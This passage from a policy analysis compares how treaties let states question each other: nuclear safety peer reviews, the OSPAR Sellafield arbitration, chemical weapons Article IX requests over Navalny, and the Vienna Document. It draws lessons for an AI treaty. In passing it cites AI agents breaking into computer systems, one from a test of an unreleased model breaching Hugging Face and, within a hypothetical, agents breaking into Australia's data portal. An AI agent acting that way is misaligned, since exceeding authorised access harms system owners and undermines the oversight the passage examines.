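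This answer is useful because it gave Euratom dates, the name of a company and an admission that the company had not finished two of the three jobs. But it does not address the question about unexpected difficulties. Euratom may have raised that question again at the meeting, but the debates are confidential, so outsiders would not know.

The other exchanges range from pointed questions to compliments. Switzerland asked why Canada had not carried out stress tests like Europe's. The regulator replied that its review after Fukushima was the Canadian stress test, and explained how the methods differed. Switzerland also pointed out that Canada had last hosted an IAEA operational safety mission in 2005. The regulator disclosed that it had asked operators to commit to one in 2015, and that they were still debating whether it could replace a visit by their industry association. Germany, Ireland,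 Norway and Romania sent compliments, and each got the same reply: "Comment is appreciated. Thank you." Canada's total of 176 questions and comments includes these compliments.

### Does polite questioning change anything?

One objection is that a process without sanctions will produce polite questions and empty answers. The compliments to Canada support this objection, but Switzerland asked awkward questions about the same report. Japan is much stronger evidence for it. Japan's 2010 national report, quoted in Hibbs (2015), *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, stated that "Japan has ensured implementation" of the Convention. Hibbs writes that, in retrospect, Japan appears to have fallen short on the independence of its regulator and on the siting of plants. The Fukushima accident happened a month before the meeting that would have reviewed this report, but earlier reviews,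 which began in 1999, had not led Japan to correct these faults.

Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, concludes that the treaty's monitoring was ineffective and recommends a stronger system. Part of the problem is that states base their questions on each other's reports about themselves. After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA found that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites. A government that has misjudged a hazard will probably repeat the error in its report, and a foreign reader would need independent knowledge of the Japanese coast to notice.

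Confidentiality may have made this worse. According to GAO, the public summary of the 2008 meeting mentioned concerns about the independence of some countries' regulators but did not name the countries. If Japan was one of them, the Japanese public could not have learned this from the summary.

Some evidence suggests that the questions do have an effect. GAO found that, in response to other parties' questions about its report for the 2008 review, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits for workers and the public with state governments and plant operators, though it did not commit to adopting them. Chinese and Pakistani representatives told GAO that the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. That is a bigger change, but it may be due to the obligation in Article 8 rather than the questioning. US officials also said that, even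 before any questions are asked, regulators and operators think harder about routine procedures because they know their peers will read the report.

Nearly all respondents to GAO's survey considered the Convention useful. The survey deserves limited weight because only 32 of 64 parties completed it, they were judging a process they ran themselves, and GAO published the results less than a year before Fukushima. Half of the respondents also said the lack of performance measures limited the Convention's usefulness. Hibbs thinks the Convention may well have raised standards but that its success "can't really be quantified".

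Governments have been unwilling to test whether sanctions would have helped. After Fukushima, China, India and the United States rejected proposals to make IAEA safety standards and outside reviews compulsory. Switzerland then proposed binding safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones, but the proposal failed in 2015, largely because countries with older reactors feared having to close them. Opponents argued that some nuclear states would stay out of a stricter treaty. On this record, routine questioning is a good way to get information and sometimes prompts a willing regulator to act, but it is a poor way to catch a regulator that is too close to its industry.

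### What would carry over to AI

Much of the procedure would work for AI evaluations and safeguards. Each government could report on what its developers test for, which safeguards they use and which incidents they have had, and the others could send written questions. If every government received dozens of questions, one from Australia about how OpenAI controls its agents would not look like an accusation. A shared database would save developers from answering the same question for several governments and reveal inconsistent answers. The recipient's duty of confidentiality under Article 27 would suit evaluation results, which a developer might share with regulators abroad but not with competitors. Publishing the names of governments that fail to answer would take almost no effort.

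A three-year cycle is tolerable for reactors, which run for decades, but it would be too slow for AI. Even with the 91 days allowed for answers, a model could be out of use before a question about it was answered. An AI treaty could let parties post questions at any time, require answers within weeks, and reserve the meetings for matters that change more slowly, such as how a regulator inspects developers.

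The lack of licensing for AI is a harder problem. A nuclear regulator knows where every plant is because nobody can lawfully run one without permission. A developer can train a model and test it internally without the government knowing it exists, and the agent that breached Hugging Face came from a test of an unreleased model. But a government could answer other states' questions without requiring developers to get permission to train or release a model. It would mainly need to know which models exist, hear about serious incidents and be able to demand documents, with a fine for refusing.

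Settled engineering standards also help states understand each other's answers in the nuclear process. The Convention contains general principles, but the IAEA publishes detailed, non-binding safety standards that regulators everywhere know. When Switzerland asked about emergency control rooms, Canada could reply that all its plants had a second control room, physically and electrically separate from the first, and both sides knew what that meant. By contrast, two AI developers could both report that they had tested a model for deception but have run quite different tests. Until governments agree on common tests, a question about evaluations would have to ask how the developer ran them. Questions about the security of model weights should be easier, since computer security already has established practices for comparison.

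States can also be fairly frank about nuclear safety because the Convention covers only civil power plants on land, not military reactors. Civil and military uses of AI are harder to separate, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a foreign military's. An honest answer about a model's abilities may therefore reveal something about national power. Questions about safeguards and incidents would carry less of this risk than questions about a model's most dangerous abilities.

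The nuclear process assumes that one government controls each plant. Because of the war in Ukraine, this is no longer true at Zaporizhzhia. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the Russian presence there prevents Ukraine's regulator from exercising effective control. With AI, divided control would be common even in peacetime, because a developer in one country can run its model in data centres in another, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. An AI treaty would have to specify which government must answer questions about a model. The developer's home state is the natural choice for questions about testing. If an incident involves a copy that someone else has modified, the state where that person or company is based may be the only one able to find out what happened.

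## The dispute between Ireland and Britain over secret Sellafield reports

In July 2003 Ireland lost an arbitration against the United Kingdom over figures withheld from two reports on a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. Ireland had relied on Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty that protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. The tribunal held that Article 9 obliges a state to hand over the information covered by the article, but that these figures were not covered. It therefore did not consider whether the United Kingdom had good reason to keep them secret.

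### How the figures came to be missing

State-owned British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) finished building the plant in 1996. The plant was meant to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel by blending plutonium and uranium recovered from spent reactor fuel. European law allowed a government to approve a new source of radiation only if the benefits outweighed the harm to health. Britain's Environment Agency considered the radiation from the plant's discharges negligible and the other effects broadly neutral, so approval came to depend on the economic case.

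In 1997 the agency hired PA Consulting Group to examine that case and advise on what it could publish. PA recommended withholding anything that would help competitors, breach a contract's confidentiality terms, or let customers or competitors understand the economics of the business. The last criterion would cover almost any cost figure. In the public version, PA replaced each passage it cut with a box describing what was missing and why, and replaced some numbers with words like "significant" or "minor". Ministers restored some of this material in 1999.

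Ireland asked for the complete report in July 1999 and first invoked Article 9 on 25 May 2000. Britain refused 155 days later, saying it did not wish to harm "the commercial interests of an enterprise". Ireland requested arbitration on 15 June 2001.

Meanwhile, a second consultancy, Arthur D. Little, had been reviewing an updated business case, and in July 2001 ministers released its report with more figures removed. When Ireland asked for the full text, Britain refused for a different reason, arguing that the missing material fell outside Article 9 altogether. The award in the United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003) explains that the case depended on this second reason. Ministers approved the plant on 3 October 2001, before the tribunal had a chairman.

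### What Article 9 promises

Article 9(1) of OSPAR's *Convention Text* (1992) requires public authorities to make information available to any person or organisation that makes a "reasonable request". The threshold for a request is very low, since the requester does not have to prove an interest and the authorities may not charge unreasonable fees. The authorities must provide the information as soon as possible, and within two months at most, whereas Article 63 of TRIPS sets no firm deadline.

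Article 9(2) defines what the duty covers. It is "any available information" on:

- the state of the maritime area, meaning the sea, the seabed and coastal waters;
- activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect" that area;
- activities or measures introduced in accordance with the Convention.

Article 9(3) lets states refuse requests on seven grounds, in accordance with their own law and applicable international rules. One ground is "commercial and industrial confidentiality". Unlike the exception in TRIPS Article 63.4, it does not expressly require the commercial interest to be legitimate. Other grounds include national defence, open investigations and material that a third party supplied without being legally required to. Article 9(4) requires the state to give reasons for refusing.

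### Could Ireland enforce the right?

Britain first argued that Ireland had no case to bring. Article 9 of the Convention requires states to "ensure that their competent authorities are required" to disclose information, and Britain had passed regulations in 1992 to do this. Britain therefore argued that a complaint about a particular refusal belonged in the British courts. Ireland replied that it could not invoke the Convention there, because Britain had never made it part of English law.

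Gavan Griffith, the arbitrator Ireland had appointed, and Lord Mustill, Britain's appointee, rejected Britain's argument. They concluded that Article 9(1) imposed an "obligation of result", meaning that the state must actually disclose the information. They noted that the Convention's drafters had used weaker and stronger verbs for different duties, and had chosen a strong one, "shall ensure", for this duty. The drafters had also referred to national law in the exceptions but not in the duty itself. The two arbitrators added that a state remains responsible to other states for what its officials do, even if its legislation is sound.

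The chairman, W. Michael Reisman, disagreed, arguing that Ireland's reading ignored the words about national authorities. He also thought the two-month limit suited a domestic procedure, since an arbitration could not finish in that time. The award indeed came 1,133 days after Ireland first invoked Article 9. But if his reading of the law was right, a state could pass a good disclosure law and apply it badly without being liable under international law. McDorman (2004), in *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, remarks on the unusual majority, in which the two governments' appointees outvoted the chairman. The ruling is more persuasive because Britain's own appointee rejected Britain's reading.

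### Why the figures did not count

Ireland listed 14 kinds of missing information, including the plant's capacity, maximum throughput and lifespan, the number of employees, sales forecasts, the price of the fuel and the likely number of plutonium shipments.

Ireland wanted the tribunal to consider each report as a whole. It argued that without the Arthur D. Little report, the plant would have discharged nothing into the Irish Sea, so everything in the report was information on an activity affecting the sea. Britain replied that the relevant activity was the discharge of radioactive material, not the plant's whole business, and that Ireland's reading would invite "fishing expeditions".

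On this question Lord Mustill joined Reisman in finding for Britain. They accepted that "any available information" was a broad phrase and that planned activities counted as well as current ones. But they held that Article 9 covered only information relating to the state of the sea and was not a general freedom of information law. They thought it "manifest" that none of the 14 items qualified.

The majority called Ireland's argument "inclusive causality" because it would treat anything that helped an activity to happen as part of that activity. The words "adversely" and "likely" counted against such a broad reading, since the drafters had used them to exclude activities that did not harm the sea. The majority also thought Ireland had not shown that the items met this test.

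Ireland also relied on the 1998 Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Its definition of that information expressly includes "cost-benefit and other economic analyses" used in environmental decisions. The majority refused to apply the treaty because both governments had signed it but neither had ratified it. They conceded that Ireland might arguably have won under some of the newer texts it cited.

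The ruling is easier to accept for the price of fuel than for throughput or plutonium shipments, which plausibly affect how much radioactive material could reach the sea. The majority did not distinguish between the items, and Ireland gave it little reason to, because it claimed them all on the same ground. Ireland might have done better with a separate claim for the figures most directly related to the discharges.

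By then, Ireland's independent lawyers had read the figures. The tribunal let them see the full reports at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague after they signed confidentiality undertakings, but they had to hand in their notes for destruction. The tribunal did not give Ireland's expert witness the same access. As in the WTO case, a formal dispute gave access to information that the earlier request had not, but here the lawyers could not pass it on to the officials who had asked for it.

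### Griffith's dissent

Griffith thought the majority had misread Article 9(2). In his view, the phrase "on the state of the maritime area" applies only to the first item in the list. The second item covers information on harmful activities, whether or not it describes the sea, and the third covers information on measures under the Convention, even if it doesn't mention the sea. If all three had to describe the state of the sea, the last two would add nothing.

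Griffith also objected to the order of the majority's analysis. Article 9 begins with a broad definition and then lists exceptions, including one for commercial secrets, so in his view a document's commercial character should matter only when considering the exceptions. An English judge had taken this approach to a toll motorway contract, under the same 1992 regulations that Britain relied on. Griffith would have asked whether each report as a whole was covered, and only then examined the individual cuts.

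In considering how the figures related to the sea, Griffith accepted Britain's view that the relevant activity was the discharge of radioactive material. But ministers could allow the discharges only if the plant's benefits outweighed the harm, and they had relied mainly on Arthur D. Little's calculations to conclude that they did. Nobody outside government could check that conclusion from the environmental information alone.

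He complained that the majority had decided the question of harm when the parties had barely argued it. Both sides accepted that the plant would discharge some radioactive material, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. He read "likely" as requiring only a probability of harm, not proof. The Convention's precautionary principle calls for preventive measures even without conclusive evidence of damage, so he would have made Britain prove that harm was unlikely. He thought that if the majority believed Ireland had neglected the issue, they should have asked for further submissions.

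In January 2003 the tribunal had asked about measures introduced in accordance with the Convention, but the majority made little use of the replies. Griffith thought Ireland could also win on this ground. The Convention requires governments to authorise or regulate discharges into the sea, so in his view the approval of the plant was such a measure, and the reports were part of the approval process.

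Finally, Griffith would have taken account of newer law. Britain had said that it intended to ratify the Aarhus Convention. A European directive that took effect in February 2003, between the hearing and the award, included economic analyses in its definition of environmental information and described this as a clarification. Griffith inferred that the older wording, which OSPAR shared, had always covered such analyses.

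Griffith's arguments from the wording and order of Article 9 are his strongest, and the award does not answer them well. His argument from precaution is weaker because the principle concerns when to prevent pollution, not who must prove what in a dispute over documents. The directive is also doubtful evidence of what governments agreed in 1992, since legislators sometimes describe a real change as a clarification. *The First MOX Plant Award* (2004), an article in the Leiden Journal of International Law, is closer to Griffith's view of the newer law. It criticises the majority for treating OSPAR as self-contained, which resulted in a more limited right to information than exists under other arrangements.

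Even Griffith would not have ordered Britain to release the figures at once. He wanted a further hearing on commercial confidentiality. Britain might have won that hearing too, but it would have had to justify what it had cut from the reports.

### What came out later

British law later moved towards Griffith's position. In 2013, a Mr Henney asked to see a government review of the data and communications part of Britain's smart meter programme. Everyone agreed that the programme affected the environment, but the government denied that a review of this one part was environmental information. *Don't mention the bigger picture*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon, explains that the Court of Appeal endorsed a tribunal's approach, which took the wider programme into account. *Information law* (2017), on the UK Human Rights Blog, adds that the ruling favoured Henney but did not finally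 resolve the case. Under a similar approach, a report on the business case for a nuclear plant would have a much better chance of counting as environmental information.

The capacity figures also mattered because the plant fell far short of them. *Lessons learned from Sellafield MOX Plant* (2013), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, says the plant was projected to produce 120 tonnes of fuel a year but made 13.8 tonnes in its entire life. The Independent reported that it had cost £1.4 billion by the time it closed in 2011, against a 1993 estimate of £280 million. These details come from an internal government review, which David Lowry, an independent consultant, obtained through a domestic freedom of information request. Disclosure in 2000 might not have stopped the plant, since ministers had the full reports and approved it anyway, but it would have let outsiders challenge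 the assumptions before the plant opened.

### Asking for an AI developer's cost and capacity figures

Suppose an AI treaty contains a clause like Article 9, and the US government must approve any large deployment of AI agents. The government commissions a report on whether OpenAI can afford to monitor its agents properly, then publishes it with the figures blacked out. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Australia's data portal, and Australia asks for four of the blacked-out figures.

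The result depends on how the treaty defines safety-measure information. A narrow definition might cover "available information on the state of a model's safety, and on activities likely to affect it adversely". A wide one might cover "available information on what a developer does to limit risk, including cost, capacity and economic analyses used in deciding whether to approve a deployment".

| Figure Australia asks for | Narrow definition, read as the OSPAR majority would | Wide definition |
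|---|---|---|
| Number of agents OpenAI expects to run at once | Not covered: a business forecast | Covered |
| Computing capacity reserved for monitoring them | Not covered: describes equipment, not the model's safety | Covered |
| Annual cost of the monitoring | Not covered: a budget figure | Covered |
| Price to customers | Not covered: commercial | Covered if the approval relied on it |

Australia could work out from the first two figures whether monitoring will keep pace with the number of agents. Under the narrow definition, the United States could refuse all four figures together without claiming that disclosure would hurt anyone. Under the wide definition, it would need a ground for withholding each one. It could probably justify withholding an unannounced price, but withholding the monitoring capacity would be harder to justify, particularly if a rounded figure would be enough.

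Governments have a reason to prefer the narrow definition. Almost any line in a developer's budget affects safety in some way, so a loose definition would open most of the budget to requests. Under the wording "used in deciding", Australia could ask for the figures that informed the approval, but not for the rest of OpenAI's accounts.

The tribunal read "available" in Article 9 to mean information that the government already has. Under that reading, an AI treaty with the same wording would not cover figures that only OpenAI held. The treaty could instead cover whatever information the government has the legal power to obtain.

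The exception for material that a third party supplied voluntarily would be worse. American developers mostly report on safety voluntarily, so the US government could use the exception to withhold most of what they tell it. Removing the exception might make companies less willing to volunteer information, which is another reason to make the important reports compulsory.

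## Questions about suspected violations of chemical weapons and military rules

Britain took 155 days to refuse Ireland's first request under the OSPAR Convention. A government that suspects another of using a nerve agent, or of massing troops for an invasion, cannot wait that long. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, allows ten days for an answer. The Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness in Europe and Central Asia, allows 48 hours. The ten-day limit has produced some very quick replies, but they contained little information.

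### The steps in Article IX

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state that suspects a violation several options, from sending a letter to requesting an inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Convention. All member states meet in the OPCW's Conference, and 41 sit on its Executive Council.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
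|---|---|---|
| Bilateral request | One state puts a question directly to another | Answer within 10 days |
| Request through the Executive Council | The Council forwards the question and passes back the answer | 24 hours to forward it, 10 days to answer, 24 hours to pass the answer back |
| Further clarification | The requesting state finds the answer inadequate and has the Council ask again; the Council may have experts examine the case | None |
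| Special session of the Council | The Council may recommend any measure it considers appropriate | None |
| Special session of the Conference | All member states consider the matter | Available 60 days after the request to the Council, or earlier if the matter is urgent |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a site in the suspected state | At least 12 hours' notice before they arrive |

A state may make a bilateral request about anything it believes casts doubt on another state's compliance, or about a related matter that seems ambiguous, without showing evidence. The requested state "shall" then provide information "sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised", and must explain how that information resolves the matter. Had this wording applied, China could hardly have told the EU that it had no duty to respond. The paragraph lists no grounds for refusal, not even trade secrets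 or national security.

Nobody rules on whether an answer is sufficient. A dissatisfied state can only move to another step, and most of the later steps depend on other governments. The Council does not have to set up a group of experts, and Article IX gives the experts no power to demand new information. A special session of the Conference needs the support of a third of the members, or about 65 states.

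Challenge inspections are easier to start. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The two states concerned may not vote. By contrast, an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would need at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51 (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study from the research group VERTIC). A state may also request a challenge inspection without asking questions first, although Article IX encourages it to ask. Even so, no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

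### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020, and two days later he was in a Berlin hospital. German experts concluded that someone had poisoned him with a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent. According to OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, samples the OPCW took itself contained signs of a substance structurally similar to nerve agents on the Convention's lists.

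According to Chalmers and Wingo, this was the first time states formally used Article IX to seek clarification, more than 20 years after the Convention took effect.

| Date | Request | Time to reply | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2020 | Russia asks Germany for test results and samples | 9 days | Russia calls the answer unsatisfactory |
| 5 October 2021 | 45 states ask Russia what it has done about the poisoning | 2 days | The 45 states repeat their request |
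| 7 October 2021 | Russia asks Germany, France, Sweden and the UK about their evidence | 11 days | Russia calls the answers "bereft of substance" |
| 5 March 2026 | Five states ask Russia, through the Council, about a second poisoning | 8 days at most | France sends a further note on 4 May |

Russia was the first to request information. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports that it wanted everything Germany had, including biological samples. Germany replied within the deadline. In the Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), Russia complained that France and Sweden, where laboratories had confirmed the German finding, had never answered its requests.

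Russia also asked the OPCW to send experts. The OPCW was willing if Navalny consented to the experts seeing his medical file and the samples held by Russia, but it and Russia could not agree on terms. Russia wanted its own specialists to examine the remaining samples alongside the OPCW's in a laboratory in Saint Petersburg.

On 5 October 2021 the United Kingdom sent Russia four questions on behalf of 45 states. It asked what Russia had done about Navalny's poisoning in light of its duties under the Convention, what it had found, what it planned to do next, and what the status of the OPCW visit was. It did not ask whether the Russian state had poisoned him. Meier and Kelle (2021), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called such requests the softest instrument in the Convention. They thought the wording offered Russia a way to save face, because it treated the poisoning as a possible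 failure of law enforcement.

The offer was less generous than it looked, because when the request was submitted, the United States told the media it had concluded that agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, had poisoned Navalny. Russia had reason to doubt that an account of a police inquiry would satisfy a government that had already blamed the FSB. Notte (2021), in *Chemical Weapons Impasse Reflects Russia’s Broader Conflict With the West*, argues that Russia could not change course without in effect admitting that it had lied about both the poisoning and the completeness of its chemical disarmament.

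Russia replied two days later with 235 pages, largely old correspondence, news articles and questions that a far-right party had asked in the German parliament. The reply also contained new questions for Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW's staff, which Russia sent to the United Kingdom as well. In TASS's *Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries’ request*, Russia's ambassador said the answer had arrived "two days ahead of the deadline", but it was eight days early counting ten days from the request.

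Germany responded that the document answered none of the four questions (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). The United Kingdom sent a second note for the 45 states on 8 October, according to a UN catalogue entry for its *Letter dated 18 November 2021* (2021). At the OPCW's annual conference that autumn, 55 states again urged Russia to answer, but they were still too few to call a special session. The United Kingdom (2021) told the conference that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions".

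Russia made almost the same complaint about the four Western replies. In a second document, also titled *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), it acknowledged that the replies had met the Convention's time limit, although they arrived two days after the date Russia had set. But it wrote that they did not give the chemical composition of the poison or identify a person who had accompanied Navalny on the plane to Berlin.

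Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. Russia responded that epibatidine fell outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The OPCW's director-general disagreed, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

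This time the five governments sent their request through the Executive Council. Germany (2026) told the Council that it hoped the Council would help clarify the matter. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that a response had arrived by 13 March, within the ten-day deadline. France returned to the request in a note of 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). That was exactly 60 days after the request, the point at which a state whose doubt is unresolved may first seek a special session of the Conference. In November, the UK government still accused Russia of the killing in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

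### Prompt answers without substance

A deadline for replying does not ensure that the reply is useful. Russia could claim to have met its obligation early, and it used the occasion to put its accusers on the defensive with questions of its own. Article IX requires only that a state believe something is doubtful, so any state that receives a question can immediately send its own. Chalmers and Wingo observe that Russia's questions did not obviously concern any specific doubt about the other states' compliance. A treaty could discourage this by requiring each requesting state to name the obligation it is asking about, and by specifying that a counter-request does not postpone or replace an answer.

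An empty answer does not prove guilt. If it did, Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom would be guilty too, because they gave Russia empty answers. The more important question is how much sensitive material a government would have had to hand over to answer honestly. Russia asked for biological samples and the formula of a nerve agent, which a government might have good reasons to withhold. The 45 states mainly asked what Russia had done to investigate a crime on its own territory. A government with nothing to hide could have answered that in a few pages without revealing a military or commercial secret.

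Russia replied that its police could not complete a preliminary inquiry without the evidence that Western laboratories were withholding. The United Kingdom called this implausible, since Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples. Russia insisted that the doctors had found no poison. Even if that was true, Russia could have told the 45 states which witnesses its police had interviewed and what they still planned to do.

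The evasive reply therefore counts against Russia, but it does not show who poisoned Navalny. It is stronger evidence that Russia was unwilling to cooperate, or at least to be seen cooperating under pressure.

This is harder to do when the question is more specific. In October 2023 Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine. The Convention bans their use as a method of warfare. Russia simply denied it and made another counter-request, and Russia and Germany then took their requests to the Council. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report that found Russian forces were using these agents on the battlefield. According to the UK government, OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met OPCW standards. Other governments can check a flat "no" against such evidence much more easily than a 235-page bundle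 of correspondence.

A substantive answer can also persuade other states even when it does not satisfy the one that asked. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop pests from an aircraft and called a meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Chalmers and Wingo recount that the United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that its spray tanks would have been full of fuel. The meeting reached no definite conclusion, but North Korea was the only state to find a violation among those that submitted views afterwards. Cuba did not take the matter further.

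### Questions asked in private

Article IX works better than the public record suggests. In 2003 the United Kingdom reported that it and several other states had used consultations to ask about omissions and anomalies in other states' declarations of their chemical activities. The answers usually came in writing, and the two sides then met to discuss them. Some governments corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit a facility. In other cases the two sides could not resolve the doubt because the records no longer existed.

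The British had deliberately kept these exchanges "informal, bilateral and confidential", without formally invoking Article IX, a step they would take only if a state refused to cooperate. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that a formal request creates "a very public stage" and that confidence is easier to build in private.

That conclusion seems sound, but privacy probably does not explain the whole difference. A missing entry in a declaration may be a clerical error that a government can correct without much embarrassment, but a government cannot undo an assassination. The British account comes from one satisfied user and includes no count of successes and failures. Private questions have also failed. The United States informally raised its suspicions about chemical weapons with Iran and Myanmar, but it still had concerns about both in 2023.

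After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England in 2018, the United Kingdom questioned Russia through ordinary diplomatic channels. Russia objected that Britain should have formally invoked Article IX. Three years later, Russia received a formal request about Navalny and answered it with the 235-page reply. The choice of channel may therefore matter less than whether the requested state wants to settle the question.

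Still, a government that has seen confidential letters made public will be more careful about what it writes in the next private exchange. Russia's reply of October 2021, for example, included letters between governments that had been confidential until then. Governments may also be tempted to go public too soon. In 2022 Russia sent the United States evidence for its claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The United States reported that the documents were too blurred to read and that it had asked for clearer ones, but that Russia called a formal meeting instead.

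### How the Convention protects chemical companies

This system covers the chemical industry because ordinary factories may handle chemicals that are also useful for making weapons. A factory's production methods may be very valuable to a competitor, so the Convention protects them with rules about what inspectors may see and what the OPCW may do with the information.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs, and a state can designate what it provides as confidential. Within the organisation, only staff who need the information for their work may have it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but the ban on disclosing what they learned has no end date. Where possible, they must store information in a form that does not directly identify the factory it concerns.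 Particularly sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the site.

The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains how to judge the sensitivity of information. Factors include the damage that disclosure could do to a state, its citizens or a commercial firm, and the advantage it could give somebody else. The second factor would suit model weights well, since a leak could help a rival even if the developer could not show a loss.

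If someone breaks the rules, the director-general must investigate and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW itself is not liable, so a company that lost a valuable process through a leak could not recover its losses from it.

Managed access covers the inspection itself. If inspectors suspect a pesticide factory of making a nerve agent, Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter. The host can propose that they choose a set number of rooms to inspect at random. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for the Convention's listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The inspectors would learn whether the factory had handled a nerve agent without learning how it makes its pesticide.

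The host cannot use these measures simply to block the inspection. Article IX gives it a right and an obligation to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. If it refuses full access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. The final report records how well the host cooperated, and the Annex limits the inspectors' findings to facts relevant to compliance.

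The Annex governs what the OPCW collects and what states receive from it, but not letters that one government sends directly to another, which is the route the British used for their quiet inquiries. A company whose secrets were in such a letter would have to rely on whatever the two governments had promised each other. An AI agreement would need to extend its confidentiality rules to answers that governments give each other directly, since those are likely to be the most common kind.

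### The 48-hour rule

The *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011) is a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It is not a treaty, so breaking it has no direct legal consequences. Under the document, governments exchange information about their armed forces every year, and paragraph 16 covers what these routine exchanges miss.

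The paragraph applies to unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity by troops outside their normal peacetime locations. A state with a security concern about such activity may ask for an explanation and must give the reason for its concern. The other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer does not settle the concern, the requesting state can call a meeting with the other state and then one with all the participating states. Each meeting must take place within 48 hours, so the procedure can finish in about a week.

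Ukraine invoked the rule on 9 April 2021 over Russian forces near its border and in Crimea. Earlier questions had gone unanswered, according to an encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*. Later that month, Russia announced it was sending some of the troops back to their bases.

In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia for details of another build-up. Russia again failed to respond. It stayed away from the emergency meeting held at Ukraine's request on 15 February, and invaded nine days later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had meanwhile questioned Belarus about its large joint exercise with Russia. Belarus replied, but the three governments found the answer inadequate. Some of the Russian troops sent to Belarus for the exercise then entered Ukraine from there.

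Russia did not answer in either year, but it withdrew some forces after the first request and attacked Ukraine after the second. The other OSCE states therefore could not tell from its silence alone whether it was planning an attack or trying to frighten Ukraine into concessions. The procedure did let them learn quickly that Russia would not explain itself, and they could combine this with satellite images and intelligence.

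Governments have also used the Vienna Document's emergency procedure much less than its inspections and evaluation visits. By the meeting of 15 February 2022, states had held fewer than 11 emergency meetings, whereas they carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. Even after relations had worsened over Crimea, Russia used the rules in April 2015 to send inspectors to a NATO exercise off Scotland. As with nuclear safety, states found it easier to accept routine scrutiny than a question that implied an accusation.

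### Two days, ten days and an AI incident

The Vienna Document's process is faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, partly because troops can cross a border within days. Under the Convention, the first answer through the OPCW's Executive Council can take 12 days, including forwarding, and the further steps have no fixed end. But a chemical question may require laboratory work that cannot be done in 48 hours. Much of the test-ban treaty's procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty shortens the time for an answer to 48 hours.

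Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Vienna Document requires proof before a state may request information. The Vienna Document sets a somewhat higher threshold because the activity must be unusual and militarily significant, and the requesting state must explain its concern. Other governments can often check that explanation, since large troop movements show up in satellite images. A suspicion about a secret chemical programme is harder to judge from outside. AI would produce both kinds of case. An agent that breaks into a foreign computer leaves traces there, but a dangerous model that a developer is testing internally may leave no traces outside the company.

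A state that refuses to answer faces few consequences under either the Vienna Document or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Vienna Document, a refusal leads only to meetings, and because the OSCE takes decisions by consensus, the refusing state can also block a collective response. The OPCW can suspend a member's voting rights, but it suspended Syria's in April 2021 after Syria had failed to comply with a Council order to complete its declarations, not because of a bad answer to another state's question.

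In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді* gives the result as 117 votes for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia. The loss was a political consequence rather than a penalty under Article IX, and the war in Ukraine probably lost Russia more votes than its answers about Navalny did. The FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, has pressed for a formal OPCW investigation, which would depend less on Russia's answers.

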